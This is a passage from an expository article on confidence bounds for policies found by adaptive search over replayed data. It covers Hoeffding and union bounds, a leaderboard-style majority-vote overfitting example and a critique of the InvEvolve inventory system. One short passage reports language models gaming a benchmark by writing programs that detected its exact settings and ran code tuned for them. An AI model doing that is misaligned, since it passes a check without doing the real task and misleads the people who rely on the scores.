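# Confidence bounds for policies found by adaptive search

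## Replay estimates, confidence bounds and adaptive search

A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what someone observes. For example, it might set how many loaves to order given the weekday, or which discount to offer given a customer's history. Before adopting a new policy, an organisation can often test it on recorded data instead of on live customers. A confidence bound then limits how far the measured performance is likely to lie from the true performance. Increasingly, a program proposes a candidate policy, scores it on the records, and uses the score to propose the next. This is an adaptive search because later candidates depend on earlier results. *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses a language model to write inventory policies this way.

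*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that statistical theory assumes the analyses are fixed before anyone gathers the data, while in practice analysts keep devising new ones based on what the same data have already shown them. The usual bounds rely on that assumption, so an adaptive search that uses them can end up certifying a policy that has no value at all.

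### Replaying an ordering rule

A shop buys bread each morning at €3 a loaf, sells it at €5 and throws away whatever is left at closing time. Its current policy, the incumbent, is to order 10 loaves a day. The owner is considering a candidate policy of ordering 12. Her notebook records how many loaves customers asked for on each past day, including those she could not supply.

On four of those days the numbers were 8, 14, 11 and 12. With 10 loaves the shop earned €10, €20, €20 and €20. With 12 it would have earned €4, €24, €19 and €24. The candidate's gain on a day is what 12 loaves would have earned minus what 10 earned, so the gains in euros are −6, +4, −1 and +4. Their average, €0.25, is the replay estimate. The recorded days on which she replays policies make up the replay window, and each day is one path. (For goods that keep, a path has to be longer, because unsold stock carries over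 from one week to the next.) The true value, which nobody observes, is the average gain over the whole distribution of days from which the recorded ones came.

Replay works here because the shop's order does not affect how many loaves customers want. In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) built Amazon's version on the same premise, that the ordering policy does not affect demand, prices or delivery times, so past records of them can be used to evaluate any policy. Stock levels do depend on the orders, so the evaluator has to recompute them for each candidate policy. In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) tested the premise with data from a year-long randomised trial of an ordering policy on about 20,000 products. Prices and purchase costs showed no detectable difference between products under the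 new policy and the rest. Demand and delivery times differed by small but statistically significant amounts, so the premise holds approximately.

Without the notebook, the owner would have only the till receipts, which record sales, the smaller of demand and stock. The four days would read 8, 10, 10 and 10, and the two extra loaves would look wasted every time. The replay estimate would be −€6 instead of +€0.25. *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (2026) contains a lemma on when sales records suffice. If customers wait for late stock, the records allow an exact evaluation of any target stock level. If customers leave, the records allow this only for levels no higher than those in force at the time, with some further conditions on the starting stock. To get round this limit, Madeka and colleagues estimated the missing demand from the number of people who viewed a product's page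 while it was out of stock.

### The radius for candidates fixed in advance

Four days settle very little. How many would? Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer that needs almost no knowledge of the distribution. Let there be $m$ independent gains with the same mean $\mu$, each between $-B$ and $B$, and let $\hat\mu$ be their average. Then for any $\varepsilon > 0$

$$P(|\hat\mu-\mu|\ge\varepsilon)\;\le\;2\exp\!\left(-\frac{m\varepsilon^2}{2B^2}\right).$$

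Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated error probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the confidence radius $B\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)/m}$, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The confidence interval runs from $\hat\mu$ minus this radius to $\hat\mu$ plus this radius. The glossary of *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) defines the stated percentage as the share of repeated studies in which the method captures the true value. The 95% therefore describes a procedure chosen before seeing the data.

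With several candidates there are several chances to be wrong. The union bound deals with this: the probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the owner writes down $N$ rules in advance and allows each an error probability of $\delta/N$, the total stays below $\delta$, and the radius becomes

$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2N/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The rules need not be independent of one another, which matters because she replays all of them on the same days. Madeka and colleagues prove this bound for a finite set of ordering policies, treating each product's whole history as one path. In their version, the radius shrinks as the number of products grows, but longer histories widen it because the possible range of a product's total reward grows with the number of periods.

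Suppose the owner has 400 recorded days and considers only rules that stay within 5 loaves of the incumbent's 10. The daily gain or loss from any such rule is at most €15, so $B = 15$. She sets $\delta = 0.05$, and her best rule has a replay estimate of €3.00.

| Rules written down in advance | Radius | Lower bound on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €2.04 | €0.96 |
| 20 | €2.74 | €0.26 |
| 1,000 | €3.45 | −€0.45 |
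| 1,000,000 | €4.44 | −€1.44 |

She can adopt the winner if the list has 20 rules but not if it has 1,000, because the lower bound is then negative and she might be making a false acceptance, which means adopting a candidate no better than the incumbent. Still, adding candidates requires relatively little extra data. Keeping the radius at €2.74 with a million rules instead of 20 would take about 1,050 days, while halving the radius for the original 20 would take 1,600.

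She may also look at all the results and pick the highest. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, illustrate the resulting bias with a simple case in which the largest of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution has an expected value of roughly $\sqrt{2\log K}$. If 1,000 rules were all worthless, with independent replay estimates and daily gains that vary by about €8, the best would appear to earn about €1.30 a day. The radius of €3.45 is larger than this error. All 1,000 intervals hold simultaneously with probability 95%, so the guarantee covers whichever rule she picks.

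Independence between days is the weaker assumption. Bad weather lasts, so a run of wet days carries less information than the same number of independent observations. The radius from Hoeffding's inequality is then too small, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error.

### Information that accumulates

Suppose the owner writes each new rule after seeing the earlier results, instead of listing all the rules in advance. She tests an order of 12 loaves, notices that most of the losses fell on Mondays, and tests a new rule with a smaller Monday order on the same 400 days. After 20 rounds she has tested 20 rules, but the radius for $N = 20$ is not guaranteed to hold, because she chose the later rules using results from those same days.

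That is wrong because the union bound covers a list of rules fixed before the data are collected. If the recorded days had been different, she would have written other rules, and the list would have to include all of those too. Dwork and colleagues note that a function's average over the sample stays close to its true mean when the function is fixed in advance, but need not when the function depends on the sample. They add that a single round of adaptivity can be enough to produce a large error. For example, a rule that copies the recorded demand date by date will score perfectly in replay but be useless next month.

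Two terms from probability theory help to state when a test is still sound. A conditional probability is the probability of an event given some information. For example, the chance that customers ask for more than 12 loaves might be 30% when the day is unspecified and 60% given that it is a Saturday. Two quantities are conditionally independent given some information if, with that information known, learning one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. Bread and cake sales rise together on Saturdays, so a high bread figure makes a high cake figure more probable. But if the weekday is already known, the bread figure may add no information about cake sales.

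Conditioning on an earlier result can also bias data that were unbiased before. If 12 loaves beat 10 on the recorded days, those days probably include a larger share of busy days than is usual for the shop. If the owner responds by testing 13 on the same days, the result will tend to overstate how well 13 would do next month.

In a search, information grows round by round. Before the first test, the owner knows prices and costs. Each test adds the rule tested and its result, and she forgets nothing. Mathematicians write this as a nested sequence $\mathcal F_0\subseteq\mathcal F_1\subseteq\mathcal F_2\subseteq\cdots$, called a filtration. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, describe each term as the information known before the next observation. For the test of a given candidate, the relevant quantity is the query-time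 information, which is everything known just before the data for that test are revealed.

Given the information available at query time, the candidate is a fixed rule, however the search found it. If the data about to appear still follow the distribution that the bound assumes, they are fresh data, and Hoeffding's inequality applies unchanged to that round. Days in the owner's notebook that she has not yet opened qualify if they are independent of the ones she has used, but the 400 days she has already studied do not.

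The standard textbook advice is to use fresh data for every candidate. Dwork and colleagues call this prohibitive in many applications, because the data needed then grow in proportion to the number of candidates rather than its logarithm. If the owner splits her 400 days into 20 blocks of 20, the radius for each rule rises from €2.74 to €12.26.

### Adaptive candidates, adaptive stopping and adaptive logs

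The word "adaptive" also covers two other problems, and people often run all three together.

When the candidate rule depends on earlier results, as the improvising owner's does, the same days are used both to shape the rule and to evaluate it, so its replay estimate tends to be too high.

When the results determine when a test stops, every extra look is another chance to mistake a lucky streak for an improvement. This can happen even if the owner tests a single rule that never changes, recomputes the interval each evening, and stops on the first evening that it lies above zero. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) states that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed beforehand. In simulations of repeated significance testing, *Always Valid Inference* (2015) found a false-positive rate more than twice the nominal one by 10,000 observations,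 and in theory it approaches 100% if the test can run indefinitely. Stopping based on the results can also bias the estimate. Shin and colleagues work out the case of sampling until the first success. For a fair coin, their formula gives an expected success rate of 0.69 when sampling stops, although the true rate is 0.5. Methods that remain correct under any amount of checking and any stopping time are called anytime-valid.

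When the logged data were collected adaptively, the amount of evidence about each option depends on how that option performed, so a plain average is biased. Bread orders avoid this problem if the owner records full demand, but discounts would not. A log of customers' responses covers only the discounts the shop offered, and a shop that drops whatever seems to be failing never collects the observations that might have corrected an unlucky start. For example, a shop might try a discount that works on half of all customers, and try it a second time only if the first customer buys. The recorded success rate is then 0 with probability one half, and 0.5 or 1 with probability one quarter each, which averages to 0.375 rather than the true 0.5. Shin and colleagues show that the bias for an option chosen beforehand always equals minus the covariance between its sample mean and its number of trials,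 divided by the expected number of trials.

The discount biases the estimate downward, while choosing the best-looking option and stopping when results happen to look good both bias it upward. Together, these effects can produce a net bias in either direction, so an analyst cannot count on them cancelling.

A remedy for one of these problems does not solve the others. An anytime-valid method lets the owner check a fixed rule every evening, but it does not remain valid if she rewrites the rule and tests it again on the days that prompted the change. Testing each rule on fresh data would not help her if, within each block, she stopped counting as soon as she was ahead.

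### Past records and future conditions

Everything so far concerns sampling error, the difference between the replay estimate and the true value under the conditions that produced the records. The owner wants to know about next month. If a supermarket opens across the street, her 400 days of records no longer reflect the shop's current conditions, and even a narrow interval computed from them applies only to last year's conditions.

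The radius also does not cover errors in the replay itself. When Wang and colleagues simulated two real deployments using actual demand, the simulated total of arriving stock was off by 13.2% on average in one and 11.8% in the other. Madeka and colleagues' bound for partly missing demand has a separate term for the error in filling the gaps, and adding products does not reduce that term.

Such gaps are best kept separate from the radius and covered by an explicit allowance. Huang and colleagues do this by requiring a candidate's lower bound to exceed their estimate of the difference between past and future. If the owner thinks conditions could shift the average gain by €1 a day, the winning rule from her list of 20 fails, because its lower bound is only €0.26. With 4,000 recorded days and the same replay estimate, the lower bound would be €2.13 and the rule would pass. But €1 may be too small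 an allowance for records that span about eleven years.

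## A search that certifies a worthless policy

The damage from reusing data is easiest to measure when every policy is worthless by construction. Suppose there are 1,000 recorded paths, each consisting of a context and the toss of a fair coin. The context is everything a policy can see before it acts, such as a customer's card number. The policy can't see the toss. It guesses heads or tails from the context, gaining 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. The incumbent makes no guess and gains nothing. No two paths share a context, and future paths will have new contexts and new tosses.

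Card numbers do not predict coin tosses, so any policy will be right half the time on future paths. Its true gain is 0, and adopting it would be a false acceptance.

### A vote among random guessers

A search program starts by creating 101 policies, each with a random guess for every possible context, and replays each policy on the 1,000 paths. A policy that is right 516 times and wrong 484 times has a replay estimate of +0.032. One that is right 480 times has an estimate of −0.04, so the program reverses all its guesses, which changes the estimate to +0.04 without another replay. The 102nd policy is the majority vote of these 101 policies in each context, after the reversals. The program replays it on the same 1,000 paths.

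Each voter is barely better than chance on those paths, but voting amplifies the advantage. A case with three policies and five paths shows how:

| | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 | Path 4 | Path 5 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | +0.2 |
| Policy B | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | +0.2 |
| Policy C | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | +0.2 |
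| Majority | right | right | right | right | wrong | +0.6 |

The majority vote is correct on paths 2, 3 and 4, where only one of the three policies is wrong, but it is wrong on path 5, where all three are wrong.

To find the size of the effect with 101 voters, let $m=1{,}000$ be the number of paths and $k=101$ the number of random policies. Write heads as $+1$ and tails as $-1$, and let $c_i$ be the toss on path $i$ and $g_{ij}$ the original guess of policy $j$ there. The policy's replay estimate is

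$$\hat\mu_j=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_{ij}c_i .$$

The terms are independent and equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. Their average therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt m\approx0.032$, and it is close to normally distributed. Reversing the losing policies replaces each estimate by its absolute value, which on average equals

$$a=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi m}}\approx0.025 .$$

A voter is thus right on any given path with probability $(1+a)/2$, or about 0.513.

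On a single path the 101 voters are right or wrong independently of one another, because the program drew their guesses separately. The number of right votes minus the number of wrong ones has a mean of $ka\approx2.5$ and a standard deviation of about $\sqrt k\approx10$. The majority is right when this difference is positive. That happens with probability $\Phi(\sqrt k\,a)\approx0.60$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Being right on 60% of paths and wrong on 40% gives an expected replay estimate of

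$$E[\hat\mu_{102}]\approx2\Phi(\sqrt k\,a)-1\;\approx\;\frac2\pi\sqrt{\frac km}\;\approx\;0.20 ,$$

where the square-root form is accurate as long as $k$ is small compared with $m$.

Gains lie between −1 and 1, so $B=1$, and the union-bound radius for 102 policies at $\delta=0.05$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2\cdot102/0.05)}{1{,}000}}\approx0.13 .$$

The lower bound is about +0.07, and a reader who trusted it would adopt the policy. Over repeated runs, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.024, so the lower bound is positive more than 99 times in 100, although the procedure is supposed to err at most 5 times in 100. If every guess also cost 0.05, the policy would lose money on average, but its lower bound would usually still be positive.

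The construction comes from machine-learning competitions, in which entrants submit predictions of hidden labels and see a score each time. Blum and Hardt devised it in *The Ladder* (2015) as an attack on the public leaderboard. Their version drops the losing policies instead of reversing them. That leaves about half as many voters and would lower the expected estimate here to about 0.14, still above the radius. Zheng reversed the losing policies, as above, in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). In his simulation with 1,000 labels, the share of correct predictions rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions, close to the 79% given by the formula.

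With 1,000 paths, the vote's expected estimate overtakes the radius at 37 random policies. After that the gap widens quickly:

| Random policies tested | Radius | Expected estimate of the vote | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.11 | 0.07 | −0.04 |
| 101 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 10,001 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

The radius grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) gives this as the error to expect when earlier results don't influence later candidates. The vote's error at first grows with the square root of the number of policies.

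For a given number of policies, the false gain and the radius both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$ as the record gets longer, so their ratio stays the same. With 100,000 paths and 101 random policies, the expected estimate is 0.020 and the radius is 0.013, so the bound still certifies the policy.

### The same policy on new paths

We can now replay the 102nd policy on 1,000 paths that the program has never used. Its guesses for the new contexts come from the same 101 random assignments, with the same reversals, but no test has compared those guesses with the new tosses, so the reversals no longer help. The majority is right about half the time, and the policy's estimate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.032. The radius for this single candidate is 0.086, so the lower bound will almost always be negative and the policy will fail, as it should.

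Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 hidden labels. They computed the public score from 4,000 of them and used the other 8,000 as a check. After the attack, the final vote did far better than chance on those 4,000, but its error rate on the other 8,000 stayed close to one half.

### The step that fails

The argument for the radius uses the wrong probability for the last test. By Hoeffding's inequality, it takes the probability that a single estimate misses its true value by 0.13 or more to be at most $\delta/102$, or about 0.0005, and then adds up 102 such probabilities using the union bound. Hoeffding's inequality does apply to the 101 random policies, because the program drew them without using the coins, and in a typical run all their estimates lie within 0.1 of zero. The union bound is also valid, because it holds for any events, however they depend on one another. For the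 last test, however, the probability of a miss is above 0.99.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a policy that doesn't depend on how the coins fall. For any one such policy, only a small share of the possible outcomes gives a badly misleading estimate. But the 102nd policy does depend on the coins. If the 37th random policy had been right on 499 paths instead of 501, the program would have reversed it, and the majority would have guessed differently on some contexts. However the coins fall, the search builds a policy for which that outcome is one of the rare misleading ones.

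The error becomes visible when we condition on the information available at query time. Before any test, each recorded toss is heads with probability 0.5, but after 101 results the probability depends on how the voters split. It is about 0.72 where they split 60 to 41 in favour of heads, and 0.51 where they split 51 to 50. Over all paths, the toss agrees with the majority about 60% of the time. So, given the information that produced the 102nd policy, its gains on these paths have a mean of about 0.20, whereas the inequality requires a mean equal to the true value of 0. The paths are not fresh data for this policy, and Huang and colleagues explicitly assume fresh data in their proof.

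*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the same mistake for analyses of any kind. A guarantee that holds for every fixed value of the earlier outputs no longer applies when the analyst computed those outputs from the same data.

The relevant count is the number of policies the program could have ended up testing, which is far larger than the 102 it tested. The 101 decisions to reverse or keep a policy can come out in $2^{101}$ ways, about $2.5\times10^{30}$, and the coins determine which of the corresponding votes becomes the last candidate. A radius wide enough to cover all of them would be 0.38, which is larger than the false gain of 0.20. Dwork and colleagues call this large number of possible tests the traditional explanation of why adaptive analysis invalidates significance levels, and add that listing every test an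 analyst might have run is often impractical in a complicated analysis.

### A hidden vector in eleven queries

In the coin example, the union bound gives a probability that is too small. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Bandit Algorithms with Sublinear Time Complexity*, describe a thought experiment in which it gives 0 when the correct probability is 1. They were designing a fast way to search millions of items for a recommender system, where each query depends on the results of earlier ones.

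A black box contains a hidden vector of ten numbers whose squares add up to 1, drawn at random with every direction equally likely. An agent may submit eleven vectors of the same kind. For each, the box returns the inner product with the hidden vector, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The inner product equals 1 only when the two vectors are identical. The agent succeeds if one of its eleven vectors is the hidden vector.

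A query fixed beforehand has probability 0 of being right, because it is one direction among infinitely many. For eleven such queries, the union bound correctly gives $11 \times 0 = 0$. But an agent that reads the answers can submit $(1,0,\dots,0)$ to learn the first coordinate, $(0,1,0,\dots,0)$ to learn the second, and so on. After ten queries it knows the whole vector, so its eleventh is certain to succeed. Any ten linearly independent queries would also work, since they give ten equations in ten unknowns.

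This agent's success is real, because the vector it finds is the one it was looking for. The coin search has the same structure, but finding its hidden vector is worthless. That vector is the list of 1,000 recorded tosses, and a policy's replay estimate is the inner product of the list with the policy's guesses, divided by 1,000. A program could therefore test 1,000 suitably different policies, solve the resulting equations for every recorded toss, and submit a policy that repeats them all. That policy's replay estimate would be a perfect 1, compared with 0.58 for a majority vote after about as many tests, but its true gain would still be 0.

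### Small answers and distinguishable paths

Solving equations requires exact scores, but the vote needed only the sign of each estimate, so rounding the reported scores to a few decimals offers little protection. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) proves that yes-or-no comparisons between programs are enough, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof.

Gallego's construction uses groups of test items rather than coins. Suppose the items fall into 12 groups, all equally common in the population, and a program can read which group an item belongs to. In a sample of 48 items, some groups will turn up more often than others by chance. The search takes the groups in pairs. For each pair, it compares a neutral program with one that does better on group A and worse by the same offset on group B. The second program wins if the sample contains more items from A. Six comparisons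 identify the larger group in each pair, and the final program favours all six. In the population, it scores exactly the same as the neutral program. At this size, with the largest offsets the theorem permits, Gallego's result guarantees that the measured score exceeds the population score by an average of at least about 3 points on a 100-point scale. In his simulation, the average excess was 14 points.

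Both constructions depend on policies being able to tell recorded paths apart. Suppose the 1,000 paths had only ten different contexts, each shared by 100 paths. A policy would then consist of ten guesses, each applied to 100 tosses. Even the best policy in hindsight would have an expected replay estimate of only 0.08, well below the radius of 0.13, so a search would rarely certify any policy, however it used the results.

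Real policies can often tell paths apart by a date, a product number or a combination of features. Gallego had language models speed up programs for graphics chips. He found winning programs that checked for the benchmark's exact settings and ran code tuned for them, although nobody had asked for this.

### Less artificial searches

The failure seen in the vote among random guessers can also occur in an ordinary analysis, without an adversary. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which an analyst has $n$ samples of $d$ attributes and wants weights that make the weighted sum of the attributes large on average, with the squared weights adding up to 1. She checks whether each attribute's average is positive or negative, then gives all attributes weights of equal size with the matching signs. If the attributes are pure noise (independent standard normal variables), the true average is 0 for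 any weights, but her estimate has an expected value of $\sqrt{2d/(\pi n)}$, which is 0.25 for 1,000 samples and 101 attributes. As with the vote, she fits each sign to the noise in one attribute, so the small errors add up in the same direction.

Freedman's paradox is an older case, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues recount in their paper on holdout reuse. An analyst selects the variables that look statistically significant, then uses the same data to run a regression on only those variables. The results show significant relationships where none exist.

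How close real searches come to the worst case is an empirical question. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) reports little concrete evidence of such overfitting in the popular benchmarks of the time.

### When reuse is harmless

The failure in the coin search disappears if the program tests its 101 random policies as before but rolls dice to decide which ones to reverse. The 102nd policy is still a majority vote, and the program still replays it on paths it has already used 101 times. But the policy's expected estimate is now 0, and the radius of 0.13 is valid for all 102 policies. Reusing the data does no harm here because the earlier results did not influence the last policy.

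Reuse is therefore safe for candidates fixed in advance, and for candidates generated one after another if the results play no part in producing them. Yang and colleagues point out that non-adaptive queries may depend on one another in any way. The shop owner could test every order from 5 to 15 loaves, or let a program alter the previous rule at random without seeing its score. She could also run a full adaptive search on a separate, independent set of records and test only the finished rules on these 400 days.

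In practice this condition is easy to break. Dwork and colleagues list tuning a model's settings, selecting features and checking whether to stop as common ways that test-set results influence the model being tested. The same thing happens when a coworker who has seen the scores suggests a new rule. If the owner adds that rule to a list of 20 she wrote down in advance, the radius still holds for the original 20 but not for the new one.

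## InvEvolve: fresh replay data for every candidate

In InvEvolve, earlier results influence every new candidate by design. Huang and colleagues use a language model to write ordering rules as short Python programs. The model receives the replay results for its previous rules and a record of which ones the system accepted, then writes another rule. A typical rule for cucumbers takes recent average demand, raises it by 30% when the shop has them on display, and adds some safety stock. A manager can read and check such a rule, which would be hard with a neural network.

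The system chooses a policy for each operating period, such as the next 30 days. A policy's cost is the expense of holding stock plus a penalty for lost sales, and its gain is how much less it costs than another policy on the same path.

### Two tests for each candidate

At the start of a period, a manager names one of five classical ordering rules as the reference, which the shop will use if the system finds nothing better. The initial pool contains these five rules and the incumbent. The system replays the other five policies against the reference and makes the best acceptable one the champion, or the policy to beat.

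The search then runs for up to $J$ rounds. In each round the model writes one candidate, and the system estimates its gain over the reference and its gain over the champion. Subtracting the confidence radius from these estimates gives two lower bounds, $L_{\text{ref}}$ and $L_{\text{ch}}$. Let $\xi$ be an allowance for the difference between past and future conditions, and let $\varepsilon>0$ be the smallest improvement worth having. A candidate becomes the new champion if it passes both a safety test and an improvement test:

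$$L_{\text{ref}}\ge\xi,\qquad L_{\text{ch}}\ge\varepsilon+\xi .$$

Suppose $\xi=0.05$, $\varepsilon=0.02$ and the radius is 0.04. A candidate with an estimated gain of 0.15 over the reference has a lower bound of 0.11 and passes the safety test. If its estimated gain over the champion is 0.09, the lower bound on that gain is 0.05, below the required 0.07, so the champion stays.

If the estimate is within one radius of the truth, the true average gain under the recorded conditions is at least the lower bound. If future conditions also change that average by at most $\xi$, a candidate that meets the thresholds has a future average gain of at least 0 over the reference and at least $\varepsilon$ over the champion. Both conclusions depend on the estimate being within one radius of the truth for every comparison the search makes.

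Among the policies that pass the safety test, the system deploys the one with the highest upper bound on its gain over the reference. All comparisons have the same radius, so this is the policy with the highest replay estimate. It may not be the champion, because every valid candidate stays in the pool, including those that failed the improvement test. The guarantee is therefore only that the deployed policy is no worse than the reference. Its true gain on the recorded conditions could be up to two radii below the champion's. It could also be worse than the incumbent if the manager chose a different policy as the reference.

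### Counting the comparisons

Before the first round, the system compares every policy in the initial pool except the reference with the reference. Each round adds at most two comparisons, so the total is at most

$$N=(\text{initial pool}-1)+2J .$$

With six initial policies and 60 rounds, $N=5+120=125$. For gains between $-B$ and $B$, $m$ paths per comparison and an error probability of $\delta$ for the whole period, Huang and colleagues use the union-bound radius

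$$\rho=B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2N/\delta)}{m}} .$$

In the coin search, this formula certified a worthless policy. The count of 125 is correct for InvEvolve only under an assumption Huang and colleagues state in an appendix.

### What counts as fresh

Their Assumption 4 concerns the moment just before the system reveals the data for a comparison. Let $\mathcal Q$ be the query-time information, which includes the candidate, the policy it will face and all earlier results. Let $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$ be the candidate's gains on the paths about to be used, and let $V$ be its true average gain under the recorded conditions. The assumption has three parts:

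- Given $\mathcal Q$, the gains $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$ are independent of one another.
- Given $\mathcal Q$, each gain has mean $V$, so $E[Z_\ell\mid\mathcal Q]=V$.
- Each gain lies between $-B$ and $B$.

The condition on the mean is important for an adaptive search. It requires that, given all the information from the search so far, this candidate's expected performance on these paths is the same as on paths in general.

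### The proof of Lemma B.1

By the lemma, if this assumption holds, all the replay estimates made in a period are within $\rho$ of their true values with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Number the comparisons in the order in which they happen, and let $A_r$ be the event that estimate $r$ misses its true value by more than $\rho$. First, condition on $\mathcal Q_r$, the query-time information for that comparison. The two policies are now fixed programs, and the gains are independent, bounded and have the right mean. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies:

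$$P(A_r\mid\mathcal Q_r)\;\le\;2\exp\!\left(-\frac{m\rho^2}{2B^2}\right)=2\exp\!\left(-\log\frac{2N}{\delta}\right)=\frac{\delta}{N}.$$

Next, average over everything that could have happened before the comparison. The bound is $\delta/N$ for every possible history, so it is still $\delta/N$ after averaging:

$$P(A_r)=E\big[P(A_r\mid\mathcal Q_r)\big]\le\frac{\delta}{N}.$$

This step makes adaptivity harmless. The inequality holds for whichever program the model wrote, so there is no need to list all the programs it might have written.

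Finally, the union bound adds the errors. With at most $N$ comparisons, the probability of any miss is at most $N\cdot\delta/N=\delta$.

There is a small gap in this last step if the number of comparisons, $R$, is random. The model might submit early or write a program that doesn't run. Huang and colleagues add up the errors from 1 to $R$, although a probability can't be bounded by a sum whose length depends on chance. The repair takes one line. Whether comparison $r$ takes place is already settled at query time, so the probability that it takes place and misses is at most $(\delta/N)\,P(R\ge r)$. Adding over $r=1,\dots,N$ gives

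$$\frac{\delta}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}P(R\ge r)=\frac{\delta}{N}\,E[R]\le\delta .$$

So the search can stop at any point, as long as someone sets the maximum $N$ beforehand. If $N$ is 125, a search that stops after 40 comparisons still has to use the radius for 125.

The union bound doesn't require the blocks of paths used for different comparisons to be independent, so both comparisons in a round can use the same paths. Blocks used in different rounds may also be related. For example, if turbulent weeks tend to follow turbulent weeks, a turbulent first block makes large swings more likely in the second. This doesn't invalidate the confidence bounds, provided the average gain in the second block is still $V$.

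### When the search has already seen the window

The proof is sound, but the description of the search in the main text conflicts with its assumption. Huang and colleagues put the whole replay window into the information the search has at the start. At query time, then, the search knows every path and both programs, and could work out each gain before the test begins. Given that information, a gain is no longer random and its conditional mean is just its own value:

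$$E[Z_\ell\mid\mathcal Q]=Z_\ell .$$

The gains are still independent, because constants are independent of one another, and they are still bounded. But the requirement that each gain's conditional mean equal $V$ fails. For the bread shop's four recorded days, gains of −6, +4, −1 and +4 would all have to equal the same long-run average.

Another definition in InvEvolve suggests the intended meaning. Each round is supposed to add the observations used to test its candidate to the search's information, which would be pointless if that information had included the whole window from the start. The two definitions are consistent if the starting information covers only the part of the window that the search has opened, and the rest stays sealed until it is used in a test.

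Hiding the raw records but still reporting scores from the same paths would not be enough. The program in the coin search never read a toss, but after 101 scores, the conditional mean gain of its majority vote on those paths was 0.20 instead of 0.

Huang and colleagues recognise the problem and list ways to satisfy the assumption: independent simulations, test blocks set aside in advance, and splitting the window. They write that if a search reuses the same paths, freshness is "an additional design requirement rather than an automatic consequence" of having a replay window. Their main theorems assume that all the intervals hold simultaneously.

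### One history for writing, tuning and scoring

The experiments do not meet that requirement. In the main experiment, the model gets 100 days of demand for a simulated product, along with its costs, a delivery time of five days and a script that scores ordering rules. It can use up to 60 shell commands to open the demand file, look for patterns, write a rule and run the script. The script tunes the rule's numerical settings on the same 100 days before reporting a cost, so each score the model receives is already the best of many attempts.

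The count of 125 doesn't describe this search, because a single shell command can run a program that scores thousands of rules, and the tuning tries more. Access to the file is also a problem. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) shows that two queries can produce an unlimited error if the exact answer to the first encodes the data, and an agent that can read the file doesn't need the first query because it already has the data.

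Huang and colleagues tested the final policy on the next 30 days of data, which the model had never seen, and compared it with the best of the five classical rules, tuned on the same 100 days. InvEvolve beat that rule for 25 of 30 products, compared with 13 for the same language model without the special training. Where InvEvolve won, its costs were 15.9% lower on average. In a second experiment, with retail sales records and 365 days of history, it won 20 times out of 30.

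These results are good evidence that the search finds useful rules, but the size of the advantage is less certain. If the 30 products were independent, a 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 65% to 94%. They are not fully independent, because the benchmark takes ten 130-day stretches from each simulated 731-day series, so the stretches must overlap. Huang and colleagues also scored several saved versions of the model on the same 30 products. The success rate rose from 62% to 83% and then fell to 67% with further training, and InvEvolve is their name for the best version. If they picked it by these scores, the 83% is the highest of several noisy results and is probably somewhat too high.

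These results don't test the confidence bound, which limits how often the system certifies a policy that is really worse than the reference. Testing it would require repeating the search many times and recording which policies passed the safety test and what their true gains were. Simulated demand makes that possible, but Huang and colleagues report only wins and losses. The five losses need not be false certificates, because a good policy can do badly in a single month, and the best of five rules is harder to beat than the reference. A policy can also win without having had a valid positive lower bound. A success rate of 25 in 30 would therefore be unsurprising whether the bound was correct, far too cautious or invalid.

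### A narrower radius without a proof

The formula was also impractical for the experiments. With 100 days and 125 comparisons, $\rho$ is $0.41B$ even if we ignore the reuse. Few improvements are that large, so almost no candidate would pass.

Huang and colleagues therefore use a different radius for short histories. They average the daily gains within each week, which gives about 14 values, and compute their standard deviation $s$. The radius is $s/\sqrt{14}$ times a multiplier from Student's $t$ distribution, the usual choice for small samples of roughly normal data. For 125 comparisons at $\delta=0.05$, the multiplier is about 4.7, so the radius is about $1.26\,s$. If $s$ is a tenth of $B$, the radius is about $0.13B$ instead of $0.41B$.

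Grouping by week also reduces the dependence between neighbouring days, which is stronger here than in the bread shop because unsold stock carries over and deliveries arrive days after the order.

InvEvolve calls this radius a screening heuristic and warns against using it to justify the confidence assumption without a separate holdout or a similar safeguard. Fourteen values provide little information about rare, very costly weeks. More importantly, the 14 weeks come from the same history on which the model wrote and tuned the rule. Tuning raises their average, and the formula has no term for that increase.

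### The price of sealed blocks

How much data would a valid version need? Take $B=1$, six initial policies, $J=60$, $\delta=0.05$ and a record of 12,200 independent paths. Replaying every comparison on the whole record gives

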